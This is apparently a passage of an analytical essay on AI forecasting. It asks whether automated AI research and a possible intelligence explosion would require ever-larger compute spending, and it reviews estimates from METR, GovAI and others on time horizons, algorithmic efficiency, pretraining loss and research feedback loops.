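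The claim that time horizons grow at a constant rate already looks weaker. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites updated METR figures in which the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 196 days over 2019–2025. At the recent pace, the horizon grows about sevenfold a year. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate of compute growth, the formula predicts that the horizon would grow only 3.5-fold a year. Training models to reason, which grew rapidly in 2024, may explain much of the difference.

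Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons overstate what AI can do in messy real work. Inside OpenAI, the length of real tasks that agents could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If Naam is right, even the delayed dates may be too early for real research.

### Whether better algorithms lower the bill

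Algorithmic progress quickly lowers the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that efficiency rises about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% range of 2-fold to 37-fold. If efficiency rises only threefold a year and chips deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year, a lab could reproduce this year's model next year for 22% of the cost.

Labs have instead used the savings to build stronger models, and the cost of frontier training runs has risen 3.5-fold a year. Anthropic's total bill is growing even though most of its models are cheap to train. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $220 million. Anthropic spent $5.9 billion on training, research and internal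 use in the first half of the year.

It can make sense for a lab to spend more on compute after an efficiency gain. Suppose a lab called Elm spends $10 billion a year on compute and earns $20 billion in revenue, which rises with the square root of effective compute. Its agents then triple its algorithmic efficiency.

| What Elm does next | Compute bill | Revenue | Revenue minus compute |
|---|---|---|---|
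| Matches its old model | $3.3 billion | $20 billion | $16.7 billion |
| Keeps its budget | $10 billion | $34.6 billion | $24.6 billion |
| Triples its budget | $30 billion | $60 billion | $30 billion |

Elm earns the most by tripling its compute spending, because each dollar of compute now brings in more revenue. It would have less reason to expand if customers were satisfied with the old model, or if rivals found the same algorithms and prices fell. In the second case, Elm might still have to build the stronger model to keep its customers.

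Automated research makes progress cheaper, but a lab's total spending falls only if the lab runs out of money to buy compute or profitable ways to use it. OpenAI still had a backlog of experiments in August 2026.

### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

If AI were already making algorithms much better, the effect might appear in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text after the main stage of training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5, measured on its own code.

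GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began solving important open problems in mathematics about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability that the models gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% to 47%.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Under the usual scaling laws, each doubling of compute lowers loss by less than the one before, so steady growth in compute should have slowed the decline.

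OpenAI credits the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and "in a smaller part to automation". It also says that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research all at once. In this account, OpenAI also had plenty of room to make its training runs larger.

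The earlier data fit this explanation well. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but TheZvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The gentle slope before 2026 is therefore the average of an early drop and a long stall. From GPT-4's release in 2023 to the 0.76 model, loss fell by about 0.04 a year, nearly twice the pre-2026 slope but about a quarter of the recent one.

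Measurement problems could also exaggerate the change. TheZvi notes that OpenAI may not have corrected for a new way of dividing text into tokens, introduced with GPT-4o. If each new token contained more text, it was harder to predict, which would hide some of the progress made before 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact, though TheZvi doubts it.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. IT之家 reports the comparison that Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made using the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score:

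| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored well below o1 and o3. So even if loss falls seven times as fast, AI is not necessarily improving seven times as fast.

The most important missing number for estimating the compute bill is how much compute each model took. If OpenAI lowered its loss mainly with larger training runs, the acceleration cost it money. If the lower loss came mostly from better algorithms, OpenAI could have reached it with far less compute than its old methods needed. Only measuring loss at a fixed compute budget could show which of these happened.

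Pachocki thinks a rapid series of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027, by analogy with AI's sudden success in mathematics. The analogy is imperfect, as he partly acknowledges, because deep learning relies more on experiments, which can require far more compute than checking a proof.

### The loop from capability to research and back

A better model makes researchers more productive, they find better algorithms, and those algorithms improve the next model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, estimates how strong this loop must be to speed up AI progress with no growth in compute or staff. The paper calls this a self-sustaining acceleration, and it occurs when:

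return to research × research gain per unit of capability × capability gain from efficiency > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. They estimate that a model with 2.7 times the effective compute scores 6.5 points higher on the ECI, which they use to measure capability. The product of these two figures and the gain in research productivity from each extra point therefore reaches 1 if that gain is about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5).

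The paper estimates the actual gain at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly found any gain from AI coding tools. Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 put their productivity gain at about fourfold, which is 9% per point when compounded over 16 points. The paper considers the staff's figure very likely too high, so the true gain would be lower still.

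At 9%, the strength of the loop is a little under 0.6. One extra point of capability leads to almost 0.6 of another, which leads to about a third of a point, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 points including the first. Automated research then speeds up progress a great deal, but because each round adds less than the last, lasting growth still requires more compute or more people.

TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes newer evidence from a METR investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. TheZvi argues that a naive extrapolation leads to full recursive self-improvement, AI development that no longer needs people, in less than a year. But in the model above, a loop with a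 strength of only 0.5 would eventually double the pace of progress, so a doubling is compatible with a loop that still depends on new compute. METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis, so outsiders can't check it.

The 15% threshold is itself uncertain because it depends on growth rates that nobody has measured well:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research inputs | Required research gain per point |
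|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 23% |

Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that efficiency across all stages of training rises tenfold a year. If that is right, the estimated 9% already exceeds the threshold. But research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold, since OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If efficiency has not sped up to match, the threshold is higher than 15%.

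### When capability pays for compute

The paper also describes a wider loop in which better AI raises output (either one company's revenue or the whole economy's production), output pays for compute, and compute makes AI better. This loop can sustain an acceleration even if AI contributes nothing to research, as long as each point of capability raises the money for compute by more than about 15%.

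Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about fourteen times as high as a year earlier. If the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 produced the whole increase, each brought in about 18% more revenue, which would be fast enough. But capability can't explain all of the growth, because Anthropic also won customers from rivals and sold more as it obtained more chips. OpenAI's revenue stalled this autumn even though it released a new flagship model.

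The loop also depends on compute growing in line with revenue. A single lab can outbid others for chips, but when all labs earn more at once, some of their extra revenue goes to higher chip prices instead of more chips.

Once labs can no longer take chips from other users, growth in their compute depends increasingly on how much AI adds to the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years. If that held worldwide, the extra output would be slightly less than annual AI investment, which is now nearly 1% of world output. AI companies would also capture only part of the gain. Executives may well underestimate AI, as most forecasters have, but the survey provides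 no evidence that the economy-wide feedback loop is strong yet.

Faster AI research might not help labs pay for compute. Models could become very good at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check each result, without improving much at the messier work that most customers pay for. A lab in that position would have rapidly improving research agents but little new revenue, and would still need investors to pay for more chips.

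### Acceleration on a fixed stock of chips

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI avoids the question of funding by holding compute constant. He argues that for progress to keep accelerating, AI must be able to do a growing share of research tasks, which he calls capability, and must do more work per chip on the tasks it can already do, which he calls efficiency.

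Automating research requires agents to both get cheaper to run and learn new tasks. If they can't learn new tasks, researchers must still do the rest by hand, and that work limits how fast research goes. When agents do learn new tasks but don't get cheaper, the lab has to spread the same chips over more and more work.

Tadepalli calculates one return for efficiency and one for capability, each measuring how many doublings result from doubling cumulative research effort. If the return is above 1, each round of progress adds more than enough research effort to produce the next. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07. For capability, he uses the growth of METR's time horizon, estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still do, and gets a return of 3.45.

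These inputs are so uncertain that Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values:

| Returns above 1 | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of simulations. An acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% figure as the probability of a software intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. If the central efficiency return were only about 6% lower, it would be below 1.

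How research inputs are counted could make a difference of that size. Tadepalli counts only staff when measuring past research effort, but those staff also had rapidly growing compute for experiments. If experiments supplied half of the research effort and their compute grew fourfold a year, the return on efficiency would be about 0.82, and progress on a fixed stock of chips would gradually slow.

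### Why many agents duplicate work

More money or better algorithms could give a lab millions of research agents, but the lab would also have to find different work for them. A factory that doubles its workers and machines can make twice as many cars, but doubling the number of research teams doesn't double the number of discoveries if the teams find the same algorithm.

If 100 agents each pick one of 100 equally promising ideas at random, they test 63 different ideas on average. With 200 agents, they test 87, so doubling spending on agents and experiments increases the number of ideas tested by only 37%. Copies of the same model would probably do worse than random, because they tend to pick the same ideas. A coordinator could assign each agent a different idea, but that becomes harder when the ideas depend on one another's results.

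Some research steps have to wait for others. If a project needs ten week-long experiments, each based on the last, it takes ten weeks no matter how many chips the lab can afford. Extra chips only let the lab run more such projects side by side. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard models leave out this limit. In these models, extra researchers can be less useful than the first ones, but enough of them could still make progress arbitrarily fast.

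Tools that help agents divide and combine their work raise the limit, and Trammell gives Anthropic's agent teams as an example. Agents should also be easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. That may bring a large one-time gain, but an explosion requires the tools to keep improving:

- If they improve at least as fast as research inputs grow, the usual models still apply.
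- If they improve more slowly than research inputs but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still occurs, but later.
- If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Trammell thinks automated research will probably still lead to an explosion, but researchers have barely studied how quickly these tools improve. One test would be to give the NanoGPT contest to larger and larger groups of agents and find the size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. If a small group were enough to reach that point, compute would also become more affordable, but for the unwelcome reason that labs would have less use for more of it.

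### Which models escape the question of money

Whether these models need someone to pay for more compute depends on what they assume about it:

| Model | Does compute grow? | Does continued progress need more money? |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | Yes, with the lab's budget | Yes, because only experimental compute improves algorithms |
| Cunningham and colleagues, research loop | No | No, if AI raises research productivity enough |
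| Cunningham and colleagues, wider loop | Yes, with output | Yes, but better AI earns it |
| Tadepalli | No | No, if both returns exceed 1 |
| Trammell | It can | More money helps only while agents can find different work |

The research loop and Tadepalli's model both assume that progress can continue without more chips for experiments, so in both, progress doesn't depend on spending more on those chips. Cunningham and colleagues name experimental compute as a possible bottleneck, which would weaken the loop as research labour grew, but Tadepalli leaves it out. If near-frontier experiments are essential, as one of Whitfill and Wu's estimates suggests, progress would still require money for more chips.

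Keeping compute fixed also costs money. At $10.4 billion a year per gigawatt, the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would cost about $20 billion a year. OpenAI expected revenue of about $35 billion in 2026, so it could probably have paid for that compute from sales. But it would have had to use the same chips to serve its customers, run its agents and carry out its experiments, while competitors kept buying more.
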